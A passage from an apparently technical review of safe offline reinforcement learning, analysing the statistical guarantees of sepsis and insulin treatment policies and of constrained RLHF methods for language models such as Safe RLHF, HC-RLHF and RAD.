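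Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) do not use a multiplier in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. Their method learns to estimate which states still allow an agent to avoid every future violation. It trains the policy to earn more reward in those states and to reduce violations everywhere else. The method met the cost limits on all the simulated tasks they tried. Their theory covers the stability of training and the actions the policy learns to imitate, so it does not bound the true cost of the finished policy.

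Without coverage assumptions that the log cannot confirm, none of these methods computes from the log a cost bound that holds with a stated probability. A user can still run a test like H-OPT's on the finished policy. In long episodes, the user would first have to mix a deterministic policy with the baseline, and the clinic would then have to release the mixture that passed instead of the original policy.

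## Treatment policies learned from patient data

Researchers can compute a new policy's true return and count its failures on a simulated grid but not from hospital records, so any claim that a learned treatment policy is safe has to rely on estimates. The main test case has been sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they do not know the best doses for each patient.

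In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London presented the AI Clinician, which learned doses from the records of nearly 100,000 patients, according to Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre behind the project. Satija and colleagues adopted its model of the problem and added a second objective.

### Survival and common practice as two objectives

The data came from a public database of intensive-care records with 20,954 suitable patients, of whom 18,066 survived. Each step covers four hours. The patients' conditions were described by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 750 states. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which gives 25 actions.

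An episode ends with a reward of 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, discounted at γ = 0.99 per step. The second objective penalises rare treatments by imposing a cost of 10 whenever a policy takes an action that occurs fewer than ten times in that state in the training data. The researchers randomly split the patients ten times, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

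The table gives the average estimates on the test patients. DR is the doubly robust estimate, and WDR is a version of it that rescales the importance weights.

| Weights | Policy | Survival, DR | Survival, WDR | Rare treatment, DR | Rare treatment, WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Clinicians | 64.78 | 64.78 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| Survival only | Unconstrained | 97.68 | 97.58 | 27.64 | 27.84 |
| Survival only | Advantage constraints | 91.62 | 92.68 | 15.18 | 13.56 |
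| Survival only | S-OPT | 66.11 | 66.05 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| Survival only | H-OPT | 65.95 | 65.95 | 13.37 | 13.37 |
| Equal | Unconstrained | 87.17 | 89.11 | 2.41 | 1.52 |
| Equal | Advantage constraints | 86.77 | 88.58 | 2.53 | 1.57 |
| Equal | S-OPT | 86.77 | 88.58 | 2.53 | 1.57 |
| Equal | H-OPT | 86.37 | 88.03 | 2.58 | 1.43 |

When all the weight is on survival, the unconstrained policy doubles the cost of rare treatments, while S-OPT, which limits changes where data are scarce, does slightly better than the clinicians on both objectives. If patients stay in intensive care equally long, S-OPT's gain of 1.33 means a survival rate about 0.7 percentage points higher.

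Satija and colleagues also examined which treatments the policies choose. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often give no vasopressor. The unconstrained policy gives a vasopressor in 562 of these states, at a high dose in 295. S-OPT with equal weights gives a vasopressor in 93 of them, at a high dose in 47. The comparison matters because an earlier study by Ji and colleagues found that the AI Clinician's model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment.

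However, the two policies also had different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of S-OPT. With equal weights, the unconstrained policy has almost the same estimates as S-OPT. The penalty on rare treatments therefore probably caused most of the fall from 562 to 93, although Satija and colleagues do not report a count for the unconstrained policy with equal weights.

### Survival estimates that are too high

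The survival estimates for the more ambitious policies are hard to believe. Overall, 86% of patients survived, so the clinicians' undiscounted return would be about 72. Their measured return was 64.78, so discounting removes about a tenth. If every patient survived after a stay of the usual length, the return would be only about 89.

The unconstrained policy's 97.68 is well above that. To reach it, a policy would have to save every patient and end the average episode after about nine hours, whereas the average patient spent 57 hours in intensive care. S-OPT's 86.77 with equal weights is possible in principle, but it would mean cutting mortality from 14% to about 1.5% by changing fluid and vasopressor doses.

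More likely, the learned policies exploit errors in the model. The unconstrained policy's chosen action appears in the training data only 5.3 times per state on average, compared with 138 times for the clinicians' most common action. With 86% survival overall, many actions with only five records will have no deaths by chance, and an algorithm that maximises survival will pick them. The evaluation used separate patients, but it still had to estimate the effect of actions with hardly any data.

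The two estimators also give conflicting results on safety. With all the weight on survival and a budget of ε = 0.5, S-OPT's rare-treatment cost is 16.21 by the first estimate and 13.10 by the second. The clinicians' cost is 13.58, so the policy keeps within the limit only by the second estimate. At ε = 0.1, it does so only by the first. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are only a proxy for real performance and that the policies are not ready for use.

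### A guarantee with no stated confidence

S-OPT's theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. According to the appendix, the sepsis experiment sets δ to 1.0 and tunes only the budget, a shortcut taken from earlier work on Soft-SPIBB. With this setting, the probability bound is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned policy.

A confidence level would not have made the result a useful guarantee. Choosing δ = 0.05 instead would raise each error limit by only about 13%, so the S-OPT policy with a budget of 0.01 also meets the constraints for δ = 0.05 with a budget of about 0.0113. With that budget, the theorem allows a loss of 0.0113 × 100 / (1 − 0.99), or 113 points, on a scale from −100 to 100, which means survival could fall from 86% to about 23%.

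With equal weights, S-OPT gives the same results as with an infinite budget. The method's safeguard against scarce data was therefore inactive for the policy that reduced vasopressor use to 93 states.

Satija and colleagues ran H-OPT, which tests candidate policies on held-out data, at several values of δ, including 0.1, so its confidence level is stated. With all the weight on survival, H-OPT seems to have returned the clinicians' own policy. Its two survival estimates are identical, as they would be without reweighting, and 65.95 is also the figure the paper gives elsewhere for the clinicians on a test set. If so, the apparent gain over 64.78 would come from a different split of the patients.

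With equal weights, H-OPT accepted a new policy at δ = 0.1. The policy's estimated survival return of 86.37 implies a mortality of less than 2%. When a test accepts a policy based on such an estimate, the test's assumptions are most likely false.

### Rare treatments and harmful treatments

A policy that meets the second objective follows usual medical practice about as closely as doctors do. The objective does not measure harm to patients, because a common treatment can be harmful and a rare one can be right for an unusual patient.

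The measure also depends on the size of the log. A treatment that occurs six times in the training data counts as rare, but in a log twice as large it would occur about 12 times and no longer count as rare. Above the threshold, the measure doesn't distinguish a treatment with 11 records from one with 138. This may be why an S-OPT policy with all its weight on avoiding rare treatments still gives vasopressors in 134 of the 722 states.

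There is still a good argument for penalizing rare treatments instead of banning them. The original AI Clinician study removed rare treatments from the data. Satija and colleagues tried this with a threshold of 100 records, and the policy learned from the remaining data had a survival return of only 11.26, compared with 65.95 for the clinicians. With the penalty at the same threshold, their approach had an estimated return of 86.75. That estimate is as doubtful as the other high ones, but the low return after removing rare treatments suggests that a policy needs the information in those records.

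### Reasons for treatment that the log omits

A penalty on rare treatments can help when samples are small, but it does not address hidden confounding, where something absent from the log affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose half the patients in one state look very ill to the doctor in a way that none of the 48 variables records.

| Patients | Share given a vasopressor | Survival with it | Survival without it |
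|---|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Do not look very ill | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Giving the drug to every patient would lead to 81.5% survival, compared with 77.5% if nobody received it. Under the doctors' present policy, half the patients receive the drug and 81.3% of all patients survive. The drug looks harmful under this policy because 74.6% of treated patients survive, compared with 88% of untreated patients.

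A policy that never gives the drug has an estimated survival rate of 88%, and with 10,000 patients its 95% lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is about 85.6%. It passes the test against 81.3%, although it would cause nearly four more deaths per hundred patients. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Baseline bootstrapping fails in the same way. Both actions are common, so the method treats their estimated values as reliable. In both cases δ still limits errors due to chance, but not the bias in the estimates.

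One reply is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strong the hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. The analyst assumes that the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ, then finds the least favourable weights within that limit. In the example, a Γ of 2 allows each death among untreated patients to count up to three times instead of twice. The lower limit for survival without the drug is then 82%, still above the doctors' 81.3%. It falls below the doctors' rate, and the policy fails, once Γ exceeds about 2.1. At Γ = 4, the true value here, the lower limit is 70%.

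A guarantee that uses the lower limit is valid if Γ is large enough, but a hospital cannot learn from the log how large Γ has to be. It would have to ask its doctors how much their unrecorded impressions influence treatment. If it chose Γ = 2 in this example, it would approve the harmful policy despite having done a sensitivity analysis.

Another option is to have clinicians review the recommendations. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a study protocol for a system that advises on mechanical ventilation, proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" in which clinicians would try to tell the system's recommendations from doctors' real decisions. Such a review could catch a policy that gives high doses of vasopressor to patients who plainly do not need them. It would be less useful against the policy in the example, because doctors withhold the drug from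 half of these patients. A system can also pass the test by imitating doctors, so passing is not evidence that it improves outcomes.

### Coarse states and lost history

Clustering patient measurements into 750 states is itself a source of hidden confounding. A doctor sees the patient's actual measurements, while the learned policy uses only the cluster. If the sicker patients within a cluster receive a vasopressor more often, the clustering creates the problem in the example even if the database recorded everything the doctor knew.

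Finer states would reduce this difference but leave fewer records in each state. The reported counts imply roughly 270 training records per state, an average of about 11 for each of the 25 actions. Half of the 270 belong to the most common action, leaving five or six for each of the others. With ten times as many states, most combinations of state and action would have no records.

Coarse states can also break the Markov property. Suppose two treatments, X and Y, both lead to the same cluster, but 90% of the patients who arrive after X survive and only 70% of those who arrive after Y. If doctors choose each treatment half the time, the fitted model gives the cluster a survival rate of 80% regardless of the previous treatment. The model therefore predicts no loss from always choosing Y, although survival would fall from 80% to 70%.

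S-OPT's guarantee does not cover this loss because it requires the Markov property. A test on complete trajectories could detect the loss, because the patients who received Y died more often. But doctors know what a patient has already received and may choose the next dose accordingly. The test's action probabilities, which are estimated from the cluster alone, would then be wrong. In hospital data, a failure of the Markov property can therefore occur together with confounding, and the test then loses its advantage.

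### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

The diabetes experiment by Thomas and colleagues avoids these difficulties by design. It uses a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. The insulin dose before a meal is

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

where CF and CR are two numbers that a physician sets for each patient. If blood sugar is 50 above the target, the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF is 12.5 and CR is 10, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. A lower CR means more insulin and a greater risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

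For the main simulated patient, the physician's initial policy draws CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15 at random each day. The algorithm considers 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area, and looks for one that brings blood sugar closer to the target overall. The constraint uses a second score, which averages a penalty over every minute of the day. With g as blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, the penalty is

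(g − 108)² / 1623 if g is below 108, and zero otherwise

so a reading of 54 costs nine times as much as one of 90. The new range must not have a worse average score than the physician's range, with δ = 0.05. Because there are only 27 candidates, the algorithm tests all of them on the full log instead of splitting the data. It divides δ by 28, to cover the candidates and an upper bound on the baseline's own score. This takes account of the uncertainty in the baseline, which H-OPT's test ignores.

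None of the 200 trials at each amount of data failed, so if the trials are independent, the true failure rate for this patient is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. After about 180 days of data, the constrained algorithm always found a new range. The comparison algorithm, which has no constraint, rarely made low blood sugar worse once it had about 75 days of data. The constrained algorithm began to return solutions frequently with about the same amount of data, so the constraint caused little delay.

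This was possible because of two features that the sepsis data lack. A computer draws every setting at random with a known probability, so there can be no hidden confounding. Each day also involves only one random choice, so there is no long product of importance weights. However, the patient has to live with varying settings. Thomas and colleagues note that if a physician used a single pair of numbers every day, the algorithm could learn nothing about any other pair.

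The baseline was also easy to beat because the physician's range included settings with CR near 8.5, which often cause low blood sugar. A candidate could improve on the average by leaving them out. A later tutorial, Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, repeats the exercise with another simulator and 2,500 days of data, almost seven years. When its developers let the algorithm set the size of the new range, it overfit by shrinking the range until it contained only a few days from the log. They prevented this by fixing the size, and they describe the example as a proof of concept. Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported that the original group was not ready to test its algorithm on people either.

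### The AI Clinician and its successors

In 2018, Imperial BRC named a trial in UK hospitals with real-time data as the next step for the AI Clinician. The Health Research Authority's official summary, *AI Clinician XP1*, describes the resulting study, XP1, as a "passive evaluation". Doctors assess the system's doses in the background while treatment continues as usual. The trial directory Syfrah lists the study as prospective and observational, with one London hospital trust recruiting and another yet to start.

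A follow-up, XP2, was planned to run the system in real time in intensive care and have experienced doctors evaluate it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a planned 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the registry data reproduced there date from February 2023 and give its status as unknown. Both studies are observational, so they can show whether doctors find the doses acceptable, but not whether patients treated according to the system live longer.

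The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), concerns the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. It used retrospective data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and used the rest for validation, according to a summary by Europe's intensive-care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

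The learned rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it from doctors. It would also start the drug earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors did. According to a summary by Lesnick, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). That interval accounts for sampling error but not hidden confounding, and the rule differs greatly from the doctors' baseline practice because it would nearly triple the use of vasopressin.

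Randomised trials are a useful check here. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide to reading such studies, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 for drugs of this type, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. If 30% of patients would otherwise die, the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.86. The guide calls for caution because this benefit is larger than the trials suggest, but says that better timing and selection of patients could explain part of it. The trials do not refute the rule, because they compared the drug with other treatment and did not compare good timing with bad.

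The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

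Systems that detect sepsis are further along than systems that choose its treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a prospective study of an alert system covering over 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors responded to an alert within three hours. But doctors had their own reasons for treating some patients differently from others, so the faster response may not explain the difference in mortality.

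Treatment policies still need attention to causal factors and prospective evaluation before deployment, according to the 2026 review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*. Trials are scarce across medical AI. By 2024, researchers worldwide had published only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026).

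### Harm to individuals behind a better average

Even a perfect trial of a new policy would measure averages, and a policy can improve every average while making some patients worse off. Sometimes these patients can be identified from the log, as with the second of the clinic's two patient groups. The clinic could then protect them by making each group's success a separate objective.

Harm to individuals within a group is harder to deal with. Suppose treatment A cures half of a clinic's patients and treatment B cures 70%. Moving everyone from A to B improves the average but leaves any patient whom only A would cure worse off. The share of such patients could be anywhere from 0%, if B cures everyone A would have cured, to 30%, if A would have cured everyone B fails to cure. No log can narrow this range, not even one from a randomised trial, because no patient receives both treatments under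 the same conditions.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define this quantity for each state. Let Y(a) be the outcome that a patient would have after action a, with higher values better. The harm rate of action a relative to action a′ in state x is

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

The policy-relative harm rate compares the action that a new policy would choose in state x with the action of a reference policy π₀:

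HR(x; π, π₀) = HR(x; π(x), π₀(x))

In the opening example, four patients choose twice between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery only the first time gives 29 and lowers this harm rate to a quarter.

To estimate the harm rate from data, Li and colleagues need two assumptions. There must be no unmeasured confounders, which the sepsis data probably violate. The analyst must also specify how a patient's outcomes under the two actions are related, using a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into one. With a normal copula, the harm rate is

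Φ( (r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / σ ), where σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′

Here r is the average outcome of an action, σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, Φ is the normal distribution function and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. If the new action is better by 1 on average and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the harm rate is 36% at ρ = 0, 31% at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1. The data do not determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

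The method subtracts β times the estimated harm rate from the reward, then learns a policy by fitted Q iteration. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, the policy learned with ρ = 0 and β = 3 had a harm rate of 0.122 and an average outcome of 5.32, compared with 0.268 and 6.06 for a policy that ignored harm. The historical policy did worse than either on both measures, with a harm rate of 0.383 and an average outcome of 3.35.

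The sensitivity analysis is less informative than it appears, because the researchers seem to have varied ρ when training the new policy but not when measuring harm. The policy that ignored harm has a harm rate of 0.268 at every value of ρ, although by the formula a fixed policy's harm rate should change with ρ. The experiments also used a fixed reference action rather than a reference policy. The definition of harm covers only the outcome of the current step, so a treatment that is unpleasant now but beneficial later counts as harmful.

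The theorem bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best policy for the penalised reward, but it does not limit harm itself. Requiring the learned policy to be no worse than the baseline would not work as a limit. The baseline's harm rate relative to itself is zero, so this requirement would rule out every change that might harm anyone. A user therefore has to decide in advance how much individual harm to accept.

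### A limit on the probability of harm

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, do set such a limit. Their method decides whether to treat a new person, where the alternative is a control condition and the outcome is success (1) or failure (0). If π̂ is the learned policy and X describes the person, the guarantee is

Pr( Y(π̂(X)) < Y(0) ) ≤ α

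where Y(0) is the outcome without treatment. Only treated people can do worse than they would have done without treatment, so α limits the probability that the next person receives the treatment and is harmed by it.

For each new person, the method computes a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would do harm, and assigns treatment only if the p-value is at most α. It computes the p-value by conformal inference, which ranks the new person's score among the scores of people in the data. Nobody can observe harm directly, but it can be ruled out for anyone who succeeded with treatment or failed without it. The method uses observable substitutes for harm and selects the records in which these substitutes are most informative.

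In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and does not require an accurate model of outcomes. In observational data, it holds only approximately in large samples, and only if a model of either the treatment choices or the outcomes is correct. It also assumes there is no hidden confounding, so it would not protect the patients in the vasopressor example.

Like the guarantee of conformal policy control, this one holds on average over possible logs as well as people. The limit α is also a share of everybody, including those who go untreated, so if a policy treats 10% of people and α is 5%, up to half of the people it treats could be harmed.

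Limiting the share of people harmed to α also means the expected success rate can fall by at most α compared with treating nobody, because the change in that rate equals the share helped minus the share harmed. But limiting the fall in the success rate does not limit the share harmed, so a limit on individual harm can be much stricter than the joint guarantee. If the clinic has no information that distinguishes its patients and uses A as the control, up to 30% of those who switch to B could be harmed. At α = 5%, it could give B to only a sixth of its patients, fewer than the fifth who receive it now.

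## Limits on harm relative to a reference model in language model fine-tuning

Unlike the hospital, a company that fine-tunes a language model can run the new policy before it affects anyone. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and in most of this research an episode ends after one response. The company can give the new model thousands of prompts, collect the responses and measure their average cost. It therefore needs no importance weights, and there is no hidden confounding because the company decides which model answers each prompt.

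In language model fine-tuning, the difficulty is measuring harm. Hospital records show whether a patient died, but there is no such record of how harmful a paragraph is, so researchers train a separate model to estimate it from human judgments.

### Scores learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers. This is the reference model, and it plays the part of the baseline. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual statistical model of their choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response y to prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

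Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores 1 higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 higher wins 95%. A neural network called the reward model learns these scores. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

A single score for helpfulness and harm has the usual weakness of a weighted sum. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected helpfulness and harm judgments separately. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer would rank high for helpfulness but low for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the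 helpfulness rankings and a cost model C(x, y) on the harm judgments.

Safe RLHF maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below −d. The developer chooses d in advance, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced reward and cost as well.

They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and from the second round on they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. The final model therefore did better than its reference on both objectives, but the method provides no estimate of how likely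 such a result is.

### A held-out test for the cost limit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, introduces HC-RLHF, which adds the Seldonian data split and safety test to give a probabilistic guarantee that the safety constraint holds.

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train the model to maximise reward under a pessimistic limit: the average cost plus K standard deviations must be at most τ.
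3. During training, adjust a Lagrange multiplier according to how far the model is from this limit.
4. Let the finished model answer the prompts in the safety set, and score the answers with the cost model.
5. Compute a one-sided upper bound on the average cost with a t-test. If it is at most τ, return the model. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The pessimism in the second step makes the candidate more likely to pass the test. K depends on the number of responses in a training batch, B, and the number of safety prompts, n:

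K = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_n / √n

Each t is a quantile of Student's distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1, and the researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. They used n = 4,000. If a batch means all 128 responses that their four processors handled at each step, K is about 0.50. The final test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the average cost, so with that K the training limit's margin is about 25 times the one the test requires.

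According to the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model with an average cost above τ is at most δ if the average score in the test is normally distributed. The algorithm as printed compares the bound with zero instead of τ, which is correct only when τ is zero. Subtracting τ from every score first would fix this.

The researchers measured the failure rate in 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, δ = 0.1, τ = 0 and 1,000 training prompts per trial. None failed. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which only just supports the claim. Because every candidate passed its safety test, the result is mostly evidence about the pessimistic training rather than about the test.

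A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a model of three billion parameters, with one run at each of five limits.

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Some difference is unsurprising because Safe RLHF uses the limit itself as its training target, while HC-RLHF uses a target well below it. A developer could also give Safe RLHF a stricter limit, but would need a test to know whether that had worked.

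The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, which may explain part of the gain in helpfulness.

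The certificate covers much less than these comparisons. It guarantees nothing about reward, so a model that refused every request could pass. It limits only the cost assigned by the cost model, and only for prompts like those in the safety set. The researchers warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### The missing zero

A more basic problem with a limit such as "average cost at most zero" is that comparison data cannot determine where zero should be. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of its predictions. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, so the position of zero depends on the network's starting weights and the details of training, which are unrelated to harm.

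The added constant can also differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a shift that depends on the prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. In the example below, each model gives one response to each of two equally common prompts, and the last two columns add 3 to every score for the first prompt.

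| | Reference | New model | Reference, shifted | New model, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Second prompt | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Average cost | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both sets of scores fit the annotators' choices equally well. The new model meets a limit of zero under the original scores and exceeds it under the shifted ones, but its average cost is 0.5 below the reference model's in both cases. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes both models' costs by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, as long as both models answer the same prompts.

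That is the main argument for a relative limit here, and it is stronger than in the clinic, where a side-effect rate of 9% is meaningful on its own. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the unit of the scores also has a meaning, and a slack of 0.1 on the cost corresponds to a response that annotators would call more harmful than the reference model's 52.5% of the time.

A developer who wants an absolute limit has to anchor the scores with another kind of data. Safe RLHF uses the labels "safe" and "harmful". Its cost model is trained with an extra loss term that treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary between the two, whose cost is zero for every prompt. A cost of zero then means that an annotator is equally likely to apply either label. HC-RLHF omits this term on the grounds that it artificially inflates the costs of harmful responses and deflates the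 costs of safe ones.

Asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts would help only partly, because it would tie the scores for different prompts together but leave one shared constant undetermined. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for a different reason, which is that larger differences between responses make the annotations more reliable.

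Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use pairwise comparisons to estimate how a change to the model affects harm. They use absolute judgments of whether a response is acceptable to estimate how far harm is from a fixed limit.

Even with an anchored zero, the average cost is a poor measure of how often a model does harm. If 90% of responses have a cost of 1 and the rest a cost of −9, the average is zero, although annotators would probably call most of the responses harmful.

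In practice, the unanchored zero may have been close to a sensible limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which describes its cost model as trained with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, found that the reference model's average cost was close to zero. A limit of zero then amounts to "no more harmful than the reference", but a developer has to score the reference model to learn this, and might as well then test the difference in cost between the new model and the reference.

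### Testing reward and cost against the reference

The joint guarantee for a fine-tuned model needs two such differences. For each of n prompts that played no part in training, the developer generates a response y from the new model and y′ from the reference model, then computes

Δr = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) and Δc = C(x, y) − C(x, y′)

If the differences have standard deviations s_r and s_c, the developer releases the new model only if

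average Δr − t · s_r / √n ≥ −ζ_r

average Δc + t · s_c / √n ≤ ζ_c

Each bound can use the full δ because a single finished model must pass both. The probability of releasing a model that is worse than the reference by more than the slack on either score is therefore at most δ, up to the t-test's normal approximation. The test accounts for sampling error in the reference model's measured average, and any constant offset specific to a prompt cancels out of the standard deviations.

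Suppose that n is 4,000, δ is 0.05 and both standard deviations are 4. The margin is then about 0.10 on each score. A model that gains 0.5 in reward and lowers the cost by 0.05 passes the reward test, with a lower bound of 0.40. The upper bound on its change in cost is 0.05, so it fails the cost test with no slack and passes with a slack of 0.1. To shrink the margin, the developer only has to find or write more prompts, whereas a hospital would have to wait for more patients.

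Chen and colleagues generate both responses with the same random seed, which could narrow the margins further. The two texts are then identical until the models first produce different words. Each response still follows its own model's distribution, but the difference between them varies less if the models are similar.

HC-RLHF's published comparisons with its reference model allow a rough version of this test. On 100 prompts for each objective, GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF to the reference by 87% to 11% for helpfulness and by 85% to 7% for harmlessness. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the averages are 0.76 and 0.78, with 95% lower bounds of about 0.65 and 0.69. By this judge's ratings, the model therefore passes on both objectives by a wide margin. Win rates like these don't require a zero point on a score scale, because they come from direct comparisons between models.

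Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to over half of the evaluation prompts, so being no more harmful than that model would be a poor standard for release. A relative limit suits a developer who wants to improve the coding or tone of a model already in use without making it more harmful. A developer who starts from a raw instruction-following model can instead require the cost to fall by a set amount, by setting a negative slack.

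### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

An average can improve while the worst responses get worse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) turns to chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad outcome, and Chittepu and colleagues compare the entire distribution of costs with the reference model's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses does not exceed, so that Q(0.9) separates the worst tenth from the rest. The new model is no worse in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

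Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q from 0 to 1

This is a demanding condition, since it implies no increase in the average, in the average of the worst tenth, or in any other measure that puts non-negative weights on the quantiles.

Their method, called RAD, samples responses from both models, scores them with the cost model and estimates the quantiles. It then adds up the gaps where the new model is cheaper and requires the total G to be at least κ:

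G = ∫ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ

Training uses gradients from a smoothed version of G and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. A developer can focus on the worst responses by giving some quantiles more weight.

However, G counts only the improvements. If L is the same integral over the quantiles where the new model has the higher cost, the average cost falls by G − L. Suppose the reference always has a cost of 0, while the new model has a cost of −15 in 80% of cases and 100 in the rest. G is then 12, which satisfies κ = 10, but L is 20 and the average cost rises by 8. Chittepu and colleagues state that an improvement of κ follows only if L is zero, and they report that L typically shrinks towards zero during training. A limit on L itself would express dominance more directly.

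They trained a three-billion-parameter model with κ = 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, so that both methods aimed for about the same reduction. The table shows averages over three training runs for four of the seven weightings. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful.

| Method | Safe according to the cost model | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses against Safe RLHF |
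|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, weight near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, weight on the worst tenth | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The equal-weights version of RAD, which is closest to plain dominance, did no better than Safe RLHF. The gains came from weighting the worst responses more heavily, but the version that concentrates on the worst tenth had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and won fewer comparisons on reward. The equal-weights version lost to its own reference model on 25% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 12% for Safe RLHF. Dominance over the reference does not prevent such losses because it compares the two models' overall distributions of costs, not their answers to each prompt.

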